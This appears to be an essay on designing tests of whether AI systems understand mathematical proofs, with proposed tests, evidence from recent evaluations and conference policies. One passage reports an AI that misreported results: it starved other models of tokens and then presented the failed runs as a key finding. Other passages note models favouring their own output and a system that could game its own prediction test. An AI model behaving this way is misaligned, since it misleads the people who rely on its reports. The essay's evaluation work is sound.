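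AI libraries also contain many hypotheses that their proofs never use, and these make good trick questions. However, textbooks often explain why a hypothesis is there, so a model could answer by repeating a textbook's explanation. Claude's explanation of why one of Mazur's arguments works for the prime 17 but not for 13 is a promising example, but it came after a reviewer's remark and concerned a theorem from 1977.

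One test is whether the AI can find errors planted in a proof. This is too easy in a Lean proof, because the checker finds the error. Examiners should instead use a proof written in prose, such as Liu's 700-page account of the Riemann proof, and rewrite some correct passages as well so that a change of style doesn't give the error away.

The results so far are mixed. Ryu says that models found errors in his reasoning, some of them major. But when he used ChatGPT to work on an open problem in optimisation, it kept giving him incorrect proofs, and he had to check every step himself. The earlier study of proof grading also showed that polished writing can mislead AI graders.

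Tools seem to matter a great deal in checking research. *A Society of 936 AI Scientists* (Maier, 2026) describes an experiment in which AI agents wrote and reviewed research for twelve weeks. They were reliable checkers when they could run the code. An informal proof has no code to run, so their success doesn't tell us how well a model would check one.

**Naming the hard step.** Before the proof is finished, the system predicts which of the remaining lemmas will be hardest, and examiners seal its answer. If 50 lemmas remain and the system names five, a random choice would include an average of 0.5 of the five hardest. Someone else should finish the proof, because a system that finishes it alone can make its prediction come true by spending more time on the lemmas it chose.

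Results from other kinds of research suggest that current models may find this difficult. The research group Epoch AI gave leading models tasks from its own work and graded them as it would grade an employee. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) summarises the October 2026 round, in which GPT-6 Astra ran an experiment on other models. It allowed them too few tokens, so 22% of the runs produced no answer. It then reported these failures as a key finding about the models' abilities.

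Newer models had the same problem. In November, Epoch AI tested six models, including Claude Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra, and none met its standard for employees. Kelly Hong reports in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (2026) that in research tasks the models struggled to pick out the key findings and relied on their first attempts. They also preferred their own output to better work by people, which is a reason not to let a model grade its own summary.

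These tasks involved AI research, data and charts, not proofs. A model that is poor at judging which experimental results matter might still be good at judging which lemmas matter, but it would be unwise to assume this without testing it.

One test is to ask the model to prove a variant of the theorem. The variant has to be new, or the model may have seen its proof. It also has to be the right difficulty, because renaming a variable takes no understanding, and a variant that needs a major new idea could defeat someone who fully understands the original proof. Testers could calibrate the difficulty by keeping only the variants that most specialists can prove after studying the original proof.

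First Proof, a February 2026 challenge, used ten research questions that were unlikely to be in any model's training data. Quanta Magazine reports that AI models solved more than half of them within a week, with varying amounts of human help. But the questions were separate, so they tested whether the models could find proofs, not whether they understood one they had already written.

Owen and Bye (2026), in *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*, used a similar design in machine learning. They gave models the problem that a recent paper had solved, but not the paper itself. The best attempts achieved at most 15% of the improvement from the paper's method. This result is a reason not to treat success in mathematics as evidence of general research ability.

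**Tracing the ideas.** Examiners list the proof's key ideas and ask the system where each one came from. Specialists then search for earlier sources themselves. If they find none, the idea may be new or its source may be obscure. If they find one that the system didn't cite, the system may have absorbed the idea in training without being able to identify its source. The test is therefore better at detecting recombination than at proving originality.

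An earlier attempt by Claude on the Riemann hypothesis is a good example of how to separate a proof's new ideas from those it takes from earlier work. By August 2026, a research version of the model had proved that at least 67.2% of the zeta function's nontrivial zeros have real part ½, up from 41.6%. Anthropic traces the result to a 2000 paper by Bombieri and more recent work by two other groups. It identifies the new idea as treating the zeros with real part ½ and the other nontrivial zeros together in a single space of functions. Copies of Claude also downloaded 54 papers to check that nobody had already proved the result, and proved it again from scratch.

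So the proof recombined known results, but the account identifies those results and what connected them. The Unique Games paper was much less helpful. Moshkovitz complained that it mentioned earlier work without explaining why that work could be used despite known impossibility results, and that many of its citations were irrelevant.

**Explaining the proof to experts.** To measure what readers learn from the system's explanation, examiners randomly assign specialists to two groups. One group gets only the proof, and the other also gets the explanation. Both then have the same time to solve a new problem that uses the same idea. *How to Read Proofs*, by Alcock, Hodds and Inglis, reports a similar experiment with students, in which those who had learned to explain each line to themselves scored 30% higher on a comprehension test than a control group.

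It would be hard to find enough specialists. If the explanation raised the share who solve the problem from 50% to 80%, the experiment would need nearly 40 specialists in each group to have a good chance of detecting the difference, and some fields don't have 80. Examiners could use fewer if each specialist studied several proofs, some with the explanation and some without.

The explanation must not contain the answer to the new problem. It might also help simply because the original is badly written, in which case any competent editor could have produced the same effect. A third group given a human expert's explanation would control for this.

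Ravi Vakil's experience suggests that the test is worth running. He and two colleagues were studying how spheres fit into certain geometric spaces, and a system based on Gemini proved a simple case for them. Vakil told Quanta Magazine that the proof revealed a structure that hadn't been obvious and showed them how a much more general argument should work. The model then filled in the details of the general proof from their sketch. There was no control group, so we can't tell how long they would have taken without it.

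### Combining the results

Passing one of these tests is weak evidence of understanding, but passing several could be strong evidence. Suppose 80% of systems that understand a proof would pass a given test, and 30% of those that don't. Passing it multiplies the odds that a system understands by 80/30, or about 2.7. Passing three independent tests with these rates multiplies the odds by (80/30)³, or about 19. That would raise a 50% probability that the system understands to about 95%, and a 10% probability to about 68%.

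Failing a test has a ratio of 20/70, or about 0.29, so two passes and one failure give a combined ratio of only about 2. Examiners therefore have to report every test they ran, including those the system failed. The percentages are illustrative, since nobody has measured them for proofs.

The figure of 19 also depends on the tests being independent, and real ones wouldn't be. Suppose a fifth of the systems that don't understand the proof were trained heavily on similar exam questions and pass each test 90% of the time, while the rest pass 15% of the time. The average is still 30%, but about 15% of the systems that don't understand now pass all three tests, compared with under 3% if the tests were independent. If the tests remain independent for the systems that do understand, the combined ratio falls from 19 to about 3.4, so the second and third tests add very little to the first.

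Other things could also link the results. The same grader might be impressed by good prose in every answer, or one survey article in the training data might contain the summary, the reason for each hypothesis and the sources. Davies argues that proof comprehension in early undergraduate mathematics is a single ability, so different tests of it would partly measure the same thing. This may not hold for research mathematicians or AI systems.

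It helps to choose tests that would each require a different way of cheating. Training on exam questions might get a model through the tests with dropped hypotheses and planted errors, but it would be much less useful for helping 40 number theorists solve a problem. A sealed prediction about the hard step is also difficult to fake, because nobody knows the answer yet.

### What mathematicians now have to show

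Some institutions have started to check whether people understand the papers they submit. STOC, a leading conference in theoretical computer science, requires every submission to its 2027 meeting to include a video in which an author explains the work. STOC's *Explaining the New Policies* says that AI tools let authors make progress on important problems without understanding the problem or the area.

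STOC's *Author Video Instructions* cover several of the abilities in the table. The author has 20 to 30 minutes to present the key ideas, the main difficulties and how the paper overcomes them. AI may help with the slides, but a person must give the talk on camera. Reviewers still mainly judge the paper, but they may reject it for a poor talk alone.

STOC lists 1,665 submissions, which means roughly 550 to 830 hours of video. Each of the 99 programme committee members would have about 17 videos to watch, taking six to eight hours. The committee could therefore watch them all, although reviewers don't have to watch any.

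The larger weakness is that viewers can't interrupt a recording with questions. An author could memorize a script written by AI, although viewers would easily notice, according to Computational Complexity's *The New STOC Rules for the AI Era* (2026). The post also raises the concern that the rule will disadvantage non-native English speakers.

*How Will We Judge?* (Fortnow, 2026) quotes a statement on hiring from a group of theoretical computer scientists. They ask departments to consider at most three of a candidate's works from July 2026 onwards, alongside any number of earlier ones, and to test more thoroughly how well the candidate understands them. One suggested method is a chalk talk, in which the candidate explains the work at a blackboard. The audience can then ask what happens if a hypothesis is dropped, or why the obvious approach fails. Fortnow suggests that an AI interviewer could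 do some of this, though he suspects departments would feel uneasy about it.

These checks are reasonable for people, because someone who can speak clearly about a proof for half an hour and answer unexpected questions about it almost certainly understands a good deal. For an AI system, a fluent half-hour talk is one of the easiest items on the list, and it may show only potemkin understanding. Unexpected questions would be a much better test of an AI system than the talk.

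Both proposals also aim only to establish competence. A candidate passes by understanding the paper as well as an author should.

### Which tests could show superhuman comprehension?

If the examiners already know every answer, a test can't show that a system understands something they don't. Tests that use planted errors or the hypotheses of a well-understood theorem have this limit. A perfect score on one could still show that the system is faster or more reliable than a typical expert.

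Other tests have no such ceiling, because experts can check an answer that they couldn't have found, as they did with the Jacobian counterexample. In one such test, the leading specialists on a theorem would spend six months trying to simplify its proof, with the same library and computing power as the system. If the system's version is still much simpler, Lean can confirm that it is correct, and the specialists can judge whether it is also easier to follow. They should see both versions without knowing who wrote them. One success could come from a lucky search, so the system would have to do this for many theorems.

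The test could also use real errors instead of planted ones by asking a system to find serious mistakes in published proofs that specialists have missed for years. Specialists can confirm each mistake once they know where to look. But a tireless reader of ordinary ability would find many errors that people missed only for lack of time, so the test should count only errors that specialists still miss after being told that the page contains one.

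Predictions may be the most useful evidence, because people can grade them without understanding how the system made them. Before anyone knows the answers, the system and a panel of specialists predict which variants of a theorem are true, which hypotheses are unnecessary and which methods will fail. Later proofs and counterexamples settle the questions. If the system is consistently more accurate than the panel, it has information about the subject that the specialists lack. It might still be unable to explain its predictions, so it should also give reasons. If the reasons are good, other people should predict new cases more accurately when they use them.

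The experiment with readers can also test for more than competence if it compares the system's explanation with the best human one. If specialists learn more from the system's account of the Riemann proof than from one by the mathematicians who know it best, the system is better than those mathematicians at at least one part of understanding, which is knowing what other people need in order to see why the theorem is true. A low score would be less informative, because a system might understand more than it can teach.

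Grading all this would take people a lot of time. Cosme Llópez (2026), in *A Software Infrastructure Proposal for Mathematical Research with AI Agents*, observes that as formalization gets easier, understanding what has been proved does not get easier at the same rate. Sampling can keep the work manageable. If examiners choose 100 steps of a proof at random and the system correctly answers questions about 90 of them, its success rate on the whole proof is probably within about six percentage points of 90%. That margin is the same for a proof of 700 pages as for one of 17 million lines.
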